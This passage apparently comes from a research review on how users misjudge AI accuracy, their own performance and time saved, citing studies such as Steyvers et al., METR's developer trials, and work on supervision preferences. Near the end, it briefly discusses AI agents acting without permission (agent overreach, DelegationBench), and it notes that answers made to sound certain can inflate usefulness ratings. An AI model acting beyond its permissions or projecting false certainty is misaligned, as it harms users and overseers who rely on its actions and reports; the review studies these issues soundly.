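Underestimation is also unlikely when errors are very rare. If a system is wrong once in a hundred cases and each user sees 30, about 74% of users will see no errors. Many of them will reasonably answer "30 out of 30", which is right for the cases they saw but slightly too high for the system overall. The other users will see at least one error, and even an estimate of 29 out of 30 is below the system's long-run accuracy of 99%. With a system this good, researchers should report the two groups separately, because an average would mostly reflect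 how many users happened to see an error.

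## How accuracy estimates err when users cannot easily check the output

People who use a language model often never learn whether its answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may act on the reply without checking it. If an agent wrongly reports that no file in a folder mentions a refund, the user will probably not discover the mistake. In several studies, users overestimated how accurate these systems were, whereas people who can see a decision aid's mistakes often underestimate its accuracy.

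### Judging an answer by its explanation

The most detailed evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; journal version January 2025). In the study, 301 participants each saw AI answers to 40 questions, in most cases with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

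The researchers also calculated each model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which chatbot users normally don't see. They used two measures to compare both kinds of confidence with the correct answers.

*Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If users are about 90% confident in each answer in a group and only 60% are right, the gap for that group is about 30 points. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 50%, and perfect separation scores 100%.

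| Answers from | Whose confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's | 10 points | 75% |
| | Users', usual explanations | 26 points | 59% |
| | Users', matched wording | 15 points | 69% |
| PaLM 2 | The model's | 15 points | 75% |
| | Users', usual explanations | 29 points | 60% |
| | Users', matched wording | 23 points | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | The model's | 14 points | 78% |
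| | Users', usual explanations | 17 points | 59% |
| | Users', matched wording | 11 points | 69% |

With the usual explanations, users' calibration error exceeded the model's by 16 points for GPT-3.5, 14 for PaLM 2 and 2 for GPT-4o mini. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the *calibration gap*. The *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well the models and users could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was 14 to 19 points. Users did only slightly better than guessing at this, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than other users.

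Calibration error measures how far users' estimates were from actual accuracy, but not whether they were too high or too low. Users were clearly too optimistic on the multiple-choice questions, where they often gave high estimates to wrong answers. The evidence of overoptimism is weaker for the trivia questions, where a separate measure of overconfidence was less than half as large.

The choice of questions may also have contributed, because the researchers included unusually many hard ones to cover all levels of model confidence. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a user who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed 22 percentage points too optimistic. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the questions used in the experiment.

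### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and was either long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or only a statement of confidence. Users' estimates rose and fell with the stated confidence, as they should. But they also rose with length, although the extra words did not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence.

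The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's own confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that confidence was low. This improved both measures for all three models, as the table shows. However, no participant used such a system. The researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match, and they chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerates the gain. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, calibration error was 20 points and discrimination was 65%, both still better than with the usual explanations.

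Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most participants knew too little to find the right answer, even if they knew that the one given was doubtful. The wording could be more useful to someone who can look things up and needs to decide which answers to check.

Matching also requires the model's confidence to be informative. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) finds that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that higher stated confidence generally goes with higher accuracy. But all eight models were overconfident on one of its benchmarks, from about 10 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, to almost 60 for the worst.

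### Results with a newer model

The three models Steyvers and colleagues tested are long out of date. Newer models are more accurate and often show some of their reasoning, which could make users' estimates better or worse.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates who could follow an explanation in physics, chemistry or mathematics but could rarely solve the problems used in the study, which came from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers was correct, as four were, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Different groups saw different material alongside the answers. The table's figures for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy figures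 in the paper.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Participants who saw only the answers judged 57% of them right, which is 7 points too high. Those who also saw an argument for each answer judged 66% right. Participants therefore overestimated the accuracy of this newer model too, and a one-sided explanation made the overestimate larger.

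Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was about 21 points with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments, compared with 8 points with the answer alone. The full reasoning mainly led people to accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments led them both to accept more right answers and to accept fewer wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, some of these differences could be due to chance.

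Explanations don't always have such effects. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's average confidence in their own decisions barely differed (5.70 to 5.78 out of 7) between AI advice with no explanation and advice with either of two kinds of explanation. But confidence in one's own decision differs from an estimate of the AI's accuracy, so both results can be right.

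### What stands in for correctness

Users who can't check an answer must judge it by cues such as its length or how certain it sounds. In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most people said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One relied on odd phrasing and recalled thinking "that was a weird way to say it". People who rely on subject knowledge or odd phrasing would miss a fluent wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject.

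Such cues do carry some information about accuracy. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) thought a model's genuine answers seemed more confident than its hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. But a developer can make answers longer, smoother or faster without making them more accurate, and users' estimates may rise anyway.

*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which speed and the label "AI" affected people's impressions. In the first, 113 people watched a series of choices about which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the chooser had seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed that some choices came from another person and others from a robot, but the same rules generated both.

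Participants rated faster choices as more confident. They also rated the robot's choices as more confident than the person's, with averages of 54 and 46. The difference remained in a later experiment that changed only the description, with averages of 57 for "a computer algorithm" and 48 for a person. It was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had the larger population (63 and 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming call the higher ratings for AI an illusion of confidence.

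One study traced errors in users' accuracy estimates partly to what people already believe about a system's ability. In its last experiment, participants first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54% of the time. Both algorithms then chose correctly 65% of the time, but participants still gave higher confidence ratings to the one with the better record (59 compared with 55).

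These ratings are not accuracy estimates, since a user can think a chatbot sounds sure of itself but is often wrong. However, participants also rated the AI as more competent than the person in all five experiments where the illusion appeared. The agents only chose between options, without explaining their choices, so the effect could be larger or smaller with a chatbot.

Labelling text as AI-written can also lower trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people read comments that sometimes contained faulty reasoning. Trust ratings averaged 3.69 for comments labelled as human-written and 2.88 for those labelled as AI-written. People may expect AI to be good at spotting patterns and recalling facts but not at arguing a point, which would also fit the result for emotions.

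### Estimates that carry over between tasks

Users who cannot easily check an output may also judge it by their experience with the same system on other work. But a chatbot that corrects a user's grammar and plans their holiday in the same conversation may be much better at one task than the other.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines this in the 240-person experiment described earlier, in which people rated an AI after every case. The simulated assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in one of six orders and completed 7,200 trials in total.

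A final estimate that was 10 points higher in one task went with a starting estimate about 3 points higher in the next. Someone whose final estimate was 85% on the picture questions would start the grammar task about 9 points higher than someone whose final estimate was 55%. Some people give high numbers to everything, which could produce this pattern without any carry-over. But the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted starting estimates in the next when the analysis left out participants' final estimates. Since the order of tasks was random, a habit of giving high numbers can't explain that.

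Biswas and colleagues consider it rational for users to judge the system afresh on each task. This is debatable, because a system that does well at one task may well be good at others. Carrying a judgment over from one task to another is a mistake only when users assume the tasks are more closely connected than they are.

After each case, participants also changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, requires. This happened even though they learned the right answer every time. Without feedback, participants could not correct the estimate they brought from the previous task, so its influence would probably last longer. Researchers should therefore ask for a starting estimate before each task, vary the order of tasks and record what else participants have used the system for.

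### Agents that speak for a person

Some agents are meant to answer or act as their user would. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found that users can be too easily satisfied with such agents, even though they know their own preferences best and so might seem ideally placed to check the output.

Twelve people in the UK helped design agents that represented their views on household energy. Each person first completed a survey, which a language model used to write a description of them. In an interview, they corrected the description, compared their own answers to test questions with the agent's, and had it revised where it was wrong. They later answered questions about five new scenarios, and Fell separately put the same questions to their agents.

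Ten of the twelve participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but measured agreement on the new scenarios ranged from almost none for some participants to complete for others. The agents' answers were more alike than the participants' answers, and the agents never chose a neutral option, although participants sometimes did. When an agent and its participant took opposite sides on slowing electric car charging at times of low renewable generation, the agent always supported the idea.

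Participants saw only the interview answers, not these comparisons, and they had mostly ended up agreeing with the answers because they could keep revising the agent. Fell also suggests that people liked descriptions that would fit almost anyone, and that they wanted an agent they had helped make to succeed.

Measured agreement is also imperfect, because people don't have settled views on unfamiliar questions. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to theirs and changed their minds. Fell therefore doesn't treat the survey answers as a fixed standard. Researchers could ask each person the same questions twice, a week or two apart. If people agree with their own earlier answers 80% of the time, an agent that agrees with them 75% of the time is doing well. Researchers could also replace the agreement scale with a question that can be checked against measured agreement, such as "In how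 many of the five scenarios do you think your agent gave the same answer as you?"

### Do hidden errors lead to overestimates?

These results suggest that people underestimate the accuracy of systems whose errors they can see and overestimate it when the errors are hidden. Many of the experiments with target detectors and other decision aids fit the first pattern, and the studies by Steyvers and Palod fit the second.

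The clearest exception is the hotel review experiment, where participants underestimated an AI that was right 80% of the time, even though they never learned which reviews were genuine. Perhaps this was because they compared its advice with answers they had already given. Participants in the explanation studies mostly had no answer of their own and judged the AI's answer by how convincing it looked. If this explains the difference, hidden errors lead to overestimates mainly when users have nothing else to compare the output with. Even then, people may resist some kinds of output, such as the accusations in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

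A more basic problem with the rule is that the systems differed in accuracy. The models in the explanation studies were right 50% to 63% of the time, while the decision aids that people underestimated were often right 75% to 90% of the time. If users tend to answer "about 70%" whatever they see, they will overestimate the first kind of system and underestimate the second, and the visibility of errors may not affect their estimates. This tendency would also explain the hotel review results.

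An experiment could distinguish between these accounts by keeping the task the same, varying the system's accuracy, and showing the outcomes to only half the users. The estimates below are invented to illustrate what each account predicts.

| Account | Outcomes | 50% accurate | 70% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility matters | Shown | 42% | 62% | 82% |
| | Hidden | 58% | 78% | 98% |
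| Pull towards 70% | Shown | 54% | 70% | 86% |
| | Hidden | 64% | 70% | 76% |

The accounts differ most in what they predict for the 90% accurate system when outcomes are hidden. Users would overestimate its accuracy if visibility matters, and underestimate it if their estimates are drawn towards 70%. The experiment should also have some users give their own answer before they see the system's, to test the explanation for the hotel reviews.

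*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. Participants answered difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the never-right model 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two models were equally persuasive.

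Feedback therefore helped people tell a good assistant from a bad one, rather than just making them harsher towards both. This fits the idea that users overrate a bad system when they can't see its errors, but doesn't support the idea that seeing outcomes makes them underrate a good one. However, Jones and colleagues measured whether people changed their answers, not how accurate they thought the model was. Accuracy levels of 0% and 100% would also be unsuitable for measuring estimates, because nobody can underestimate 0% or overestimate 100%.

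### Separating missing information from poor judgement

Researchers can test for the effect of hidden errors in their own studies by showing a random half of the users which of the assistant's answers were right. This is best done after the last case and just before the accuracy question, so that the feedback doesn't change how people work. Suppose an assistant was right on 21 of 30 questions. Users who saw the outcomes estimate 20 on average, and those who didn't estimate 26. The estimate from users who didn't see the outcomes is 17 percentage points too high, and the comparison shows that missing information is the main reason. If both groups had said 26, the researcher would need to look for another cause, such as politeness or a confusing question.

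If researchers can't reveal the outcomes, they can have users mark each output as correct or incorrect before giving an overall estimate. These marks help explain both high and low estimates. Users also need a "can't tell" option. If they choose it often, their overall estimate is mostly a guess about cases they could not judge.

Asking users to mark every output makes them look harder than they normally would, so they should do the marking after they finish the task. A study that compares two systems should report the typical length and response time of their answers, since users may rate one system more highly just because it writes more or replies faster.

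## Users' estimates of their own performance and of the time saved

Whether a user thinks a system helps (its perceived utility) depends on how well they think the work goes with it and how well they think it would go without it. Work without the system is harder to judge because the user usually hasn't done it.

Users who misjudge their own accuracy can be wrong about whether they or the system performs better, even when they judge the system correctly. In the invented example given earlier for the 2001 framework, the aid was right in 85 cases out of 100 and the user in 80, but the user believed they were right in 92. Even if this user had known the aid's exact accuracy, they would have thought it seven points worse than working by hand, so more information about the aid would not have helped.

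A researcher who has measured both ways of working can separate the two errors:

perceived gain = measured gain + error in the estimate with the system − error in the estimate without it

If a user's measured gain from a system is 5 points, and they estimate their score with the system correctly but overestimate their score without it by 12 points, they will perceive a loss of 7 points. If they overestimate both scores by 12 points, the errors cancel out and they perceive the gain correctly. People can therefore badly misjudge their own performance and still be right about how much a system helps.

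### Self-assessment and reliance

The 2001 framework predicts that people who overrate themselves will make too little use of a good aid. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *Knowing About Knowing* with 249 people who answered difficult logical reasoning questions. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. Each set had six questions, and the advice was right on four of them. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The table shows the results for the first set.

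| Participants who | Final answers correct | Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 72% | 50% |
| Estimated it exactly | 61% | 53% |
| Overestimated their score | 45% | 32% |

He and colleagues conclude that overestimating oneself leads to too little reliance on AI. But relying too little on AI could also lead to overestimating oneself. The AI was right 67% of the time, compared with 57% for participants' final answers over both sets, so ignoring its advice tended to lower a person's score, and a low score makes an overestimate more likely. If everyone had estimated their own score at four out of six, anyone who scored three or less would have counted as overestimating, including many who had ignored good advice.

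Between the two sets, about half the participants had a tutorial that revealed the right answers to four more questions and explained their mistakes. Among those who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates then fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that the tutorial made them feel superior to the AI. Regression toward the mean is a simpler explanation, since people whose scores beat their own estimates had probably been lucky in the first set. Overall, participants who had the tutorial did not differ significantly from those who did not in accuracy or reliance on the AI in the second set.

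The self-assessment question was also about participants' scores after they saw advice, whereas the framework is about what people think they can do alone. Participants recorded an answer before seeing each piece of advice, so the researchers could have asked them to estimate their score on those initial answers and compared the estimates with the actual scores.

### Estimated and measured scores with AI

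In the first study of *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT, with a 2024 model that is now long out of date, to help them solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Afterwards, they estimated their score, the score they would have had without AI, and the score the AI would have had on its own. The measured score without AI comes from 3,543 people who took the same test in an earlier study, and the AI's score is its average over 100 runs.

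| Correct answers out of 20 | Estimated | Measured | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI | 16.50 | 12.98 | +3.52 |
| Person without AI | 11.61 | 9.45 | +2.16 |
| AI alone | 17.74 | 13.65 | +4.09 |

Participants overestimated their scores by 3.5 points but were much closer on how much the AI had helped. They thought it had added 4.9 correct answers, and the measured gain was 3.5. This estimate was closer because they also overestimated how well they would have done alone, which offset more than half of the error in their scores. The measured gain is approximate because it compares different groups of people.

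The average estimate for the AI alone is probably a little too high. The answers vary more than is possible on a scale from 0 to 20, so some people must have entered numbers above 20. Survey software should reject such answers.

Participants also had little idea which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem, and often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer.

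Fernandes and colleagues then ran a second study with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that participants could earn a bonus if their estimate matched their score, but those with AI still overestimated. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation, since the bonus gave participants a reason to think harder but no information about which answers were wrong.

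Dolan also writes that low and high scorers overestimated their performance by similar amounts, but in the first study the average overestimate was 4.5 points in the lowest-scoring group and 1.7 in the highest. The claim that skill no longer mattered comes from a computational model of the scores and estimates, not from these averages.

Using AI doesn't always make people overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those in the group without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those in the group with ordinary AI assistance by 0.53. The differences between the study's five groups were not significant. (The paper subtracts the prediction from the score, so its positive numbers mean underestimation, the reverse of the signed error used here.)

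Whether users overestimate or underestimate their own performance may depend on which part of the work the AI takes over. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave people different kinds of support with diagnostic decisions. Support with judgement made them overconfident, while support with both memory and judgement made them underconfident. People without support had the most accurate confidence.

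### Sham AI and the placebo effect

People may say that a system helped them because they expected it to. Medical researchers call such a response to an inactive treatment a *placebo effect*. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* by telling people that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, although there was no AI and the difficulty never changed.

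In the first experiment, with 255 people after exclusions, some participants believed the puzzles were adapting to their errors. They expected higher performance than the control group did, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. A story about an AI that read heart rate and emotions through a webcam had no clear effect in this experiment, but it raised performance ratings in a second one, where 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI. The error rate did not differ significantly in either experiment.

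Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, asked participants to estimate their scores with and without a sham AI. Sixty-four people identified letters that flashed on a screen, 200 times with the AI "active" and 200 times with it "inactive". Their estimates, averaged over questions before and after the task, were 142 correct answers with the AI and 130 without it. Their measured accuracy was equivalent to about 180 and 179. They underestimated themselves in both conditions, but by more without the AI, so they credited it with nearly 13 extra correct answers when the measured difference was between one and two.

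Some participants read that the system had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but they were still optimistic. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the same negative description. Those who didn't have to show that they understood it expected to get about 20 more answers right with the AI than without it. Those who first had to answer questions about it correctly expected almost no difference, though they still thought they would be faster. Some of the optimism may therefore come from people not taking in what they read.

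High expectations don't always affect people's ratings after use. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, which they believed had AI support in two of three rounds. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but afterwards they rated workload and usability about the same in all three rounds, and their performance did not differ. Clicking on targets gives constant feedback, which may have corrected their expectations. The study was too small to rule out modest effects.

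Researchers testing a new AI feature can control for expectations by giving one group a sham version that has the same description but the feature switched off. If users of the real and sham versions report equal benefits, their reports are not evidence that the feature works. Because this deceives participants, researchers need ethical approval and must explain the deception afterwards.

### Usefulness ratings and gains in accuracy

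Developers often simply ask users how useful a system was. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) compared such ratings with measured benefits. In their experiment, 184 people tried 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answers. For each puzzle, they also rated how useful the advice was on a scale from 1 to 4.

The advice was right on half the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. The label was well calibrated on eight puzzles (high confidence for right advice or low for wrong advice) and miscalibrated on seven (high for wrong advice or low for right advice). The other five had medium confidence.

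| Confidence label | Gain in accuracy | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 20 points | 2.21 |
| Miscalibrated | 2 points | 2.09 |

The accuracy gain was ten times as large with well-calibrated labels, but the usefulness rating was only 0.12 points higher. The label itself affected the rating more, with averages of 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A developer who relied on these ratings could raise them by making every answer sound certain, even if users then made more mistakes.

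The two conditions used different puzzles, and everyone did them in the same order, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from the puzzles. This would not explain why the ratings followed the AI's stated confidence so closely.

### METR's trial of software developers

Estimates of time saved also combine a judgement of how long the work took with a judgement of how long it would have taken without AI. The best-known comparison of these estimates with measured times comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects from February to June 2025, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

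METR (2026) reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer, and that they overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average. This means they believed AI had made them roughly 20% faster. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took about 80.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools, which have improved greatly since early 2025, but it is still important evidence about self-estimates. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with a field experiment using the same people and the same measure of productivity. However, the trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the error could be quite different in other groups.

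METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

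The missing tasks are probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the results understate the benefit. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) may also have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, experiments that give everyone the same tasks, and experiments in which each developer works either always or never with AI. Fixed tasks are probably the best choice for a small product study, because participants cannot hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI. However, the tasks may not resemble the work people would choose themselves.

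### Speed and value in METR's survey

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

How much faster people work with AI can differ from how much they benefit, because they take on different work when AI makes it faster. Suppose an analyst spends four hours on a report, with or without AI, and one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would take eight hours by hand. The two jobs take five hours instead of twelve, so the analyst could truthfully claim to be 2.4 times as fast. But if the analyst would never have built the dashboard by hand, AI has saved no time on the work they would have done anyway. The benefit is the dashboard's value minus the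 value of the hour spent building it.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the value estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group, though they may have overreacted to that trial or do different work. Of seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, METR could see public work from two and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people who received METR's email replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

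Respondents' answers to the different value questions were broadly consistent, which shows some care in answering but not that the answers were accurate. METR recommends defining the quantity being estimated more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers about the gains of employees at their company. Managers and researchers may be less biased about other people's work, but they may know less about how long each task took.

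### The efficiency-gain illusion

On small tasks, people can misjudge the time saved because they overlook the work of using the tool. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total. The studies used 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. In the second study, one group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take, and another group did them either by hand or with a chatbot.

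| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Effort by hand (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People predicted well how long working by hand would take, but they expected working with AI to take half as long as it did. They predicted the effort of working with AI correctly, but expected working by hand to be harder than it was. They therefore overestimated both the time and the effort that AI would save. A single question about "time and effort saved" would not have shown that the error about time came from their estimates for AI and the error about effort from their estimates for working by hand.

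For the easier versions of the tasks, using AI took 70 seconds and working by hand took 60. Across all tasks, people spent an average of 49 seconds on the prompt alone. People reported less effort with AI, so someone might reasonably prefer it even when it takes ten seconds longer.

These predictions came from people who had not done the tasks, so they don't show how well users remember time saved. People who do a task with AI don't find out how long it would have taken without it, and the third study suggests that experience doesn't necessarily improve their estimates. People who had just done two tasks with AI were more inclined than people who had worked by hand to think that AI was faster for the next two. They also chose AI for 44.5% of those tasks, compared with 27.7% in the other group.

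### How to ask about the gain

Researchers should ask about one task at a time, soon after the user finishes it, and state what the user should compare it with. To answer a question such as "How much faster are you with AI?", people must choose which tasks to count, average them from memory and decide what working without AI means. Participants in Yu and colleagues' study were good at predicting how long a task would take by hand when they had that specific task in front of them. None of these studies directly compared questions about single tasks with questions about whole months, so the advantage of asking about single tasks is plausible but unproven.

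The following items cover time. The wording assumes that users had a standard way of working before they got the assistant.

1. "How many minutes did you spend on this task? Please include writing instructions, waiting, checking and correcting, but leave out time you spent on other work."
2. "How many minutes would you have needed to do the same task to the same standard without the assistant, using your usual tools?"
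3. "Would you have done this task without the assistant?" (Yes, in full; yes, in a simpler form; no.)

Researchers can compare answers to item 1 with users' actual working time if the software records it. They can compare the average answer to item 2 with the average time taken by users randomly assigned to do the same tasks by hand. Item 3 identifies work like the analyst's dashboard, which researchers should report separately because it doesn't represent time saved on existing work.

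Time estimates are better given in minutes than as percentages or multiples. "Twice as fast" and "50% faster" sound similar to some people, but a 60-minute task would take 30 minutes at the first speed and 40 at the second. Averages of multiples can also mislead. If AI cuts one task from 60 minutes to 10 and leaves another at 240, the average speed-up is 3.5 times, but the total time falls only from 300 minutes to 250, a speed-up of 1.2 times.

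In the invoice questionnaire, users already estimate how many invoices they would have judged correctly alone. Researchers can add the question "For how many of the 30 invoices do you think your final decision, after using the assistant, was correct?" The difference between the two answers is the perceived gain in accuracy. If it differs from the measured gain, researchers can compare each answer with the matching measured score to see whether users misjudged their work with the assistant, their work without it, or both.

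## Asking whether the system should run supervised or unsupervised

A user can believe that an assistant is accurate and saves time, and still want to approve what it does. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether users would prefer the system to run supervised or unsupervised. "Would you trust it on its own?" is a poor way to ask, because it leaves out what the system would do, the consequences of a mistake and the alternative.

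Before the OpenClaw sessions, Pochampally and colleagues asked 64 students how much control they preferred to keep when delegating to automated systems. Of these, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help, 6% preferred full delegation and 5% wanted to do everything by hand. "Sharing control" could mean approving every email or reading a summary once a week, so a developer could not tell from these figures which of the two to build.

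### Defining the options

A better question specifies one task and what the person and the system would each do. The options below are for a hypothetical assistant that pays a company's invoices.

| Way of working | Wording of the option |
|---|---|
| Manual | "I check and pay every invoice myself." |
| Approval before each action | "The assistant prepares each payment and pays nothing until I approve it." |
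| Approval of risky actions only | "The assistant pays invoices under £500 from suppliers we have paid before. It waits for my approval of all others." |
| Review afterwards | "The assistant pays every invoice. I get a list each evening and can cancel payments until noon the next day." |
| No review | "The assistant pays every invoice. Nobody checks the payments unless a supplier complains." |

The third option includes a rule because users and developers may disagree about what is "risky". The fourth counts as supervised only because the user can still cancel a payment. If payments were final, the user could only use the evening list to see what had gone wrong.

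The introduction to the question should give the stakes and the time checking takes: "The assistant handles about 40 invoices a day, most of them for £50 to £2,000. Checking one takes about a minute. If the assistant pays too much, getting the money back usually takes two weeks." If the checking time is left out, approval seems to take no effort. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had to approve all 18 actions of a simulated assistant took about eight seconds over each. That is very little time for one email, but approving 300 actions at that rate would take 40 minutes.

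"Ask me first" is also ambiguous. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI models act without permission, distinguishes an agent that needs approval ("May I permanently delete this file?") from one that needs a fact ("Which of the two files do you mean?"). A user who wants the agent to ask when it is unsure may not want it to ask for permission every time.

Asking about broad categories of action pushes people towards the middle option. Thirty-five of Yan's participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as "delete something", by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules. They had earlier judged two specific examples of each kind, such as deleting an obvious duplicate and permanently deleting an old record. Someone who would allow the first deletion and forbid the second cannot give an accurate answer about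 deletion in general. In 66 cases, a participant had judged the two examples differently, and in 53 of these they chose "Ask me first" as the rule.

This doesn't explain every "Ask me first" rule. In 22 cases, participants had chosen "automatically" for both examples or "never" for both, yet in ten of those cases they set the rule to "Ask me first". The option lets people put off a decision, so a researcher shouldn't read it as a firm wish to approve every action. Asking about specific actions reduces this problem.

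Other surveys ask how much of a task the AI should do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults "how much of the task would you want it to do?" for nine everyday tasks each, from a set of 45. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel tasks averaged 2.40 and mental health tasks 1.51. These ratings don't measure how much supervision people want, because a person can hand over all the work and keep the final decision. One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any.

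Asking what is *needed* similarly confuses what workers want with what they think the system requires. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) uses a scale from "No Collaboration Needed" to "Essential Collaboration Needed" to measure how much human involvement workers want. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) uses the same scale and asks how much of the worker's collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker might think that an unreliable system needs constant help and wish that it didn't. A survey can ask for the preference directly with "Which would you choose?"

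### Ratings: five tasks with OpenClaw

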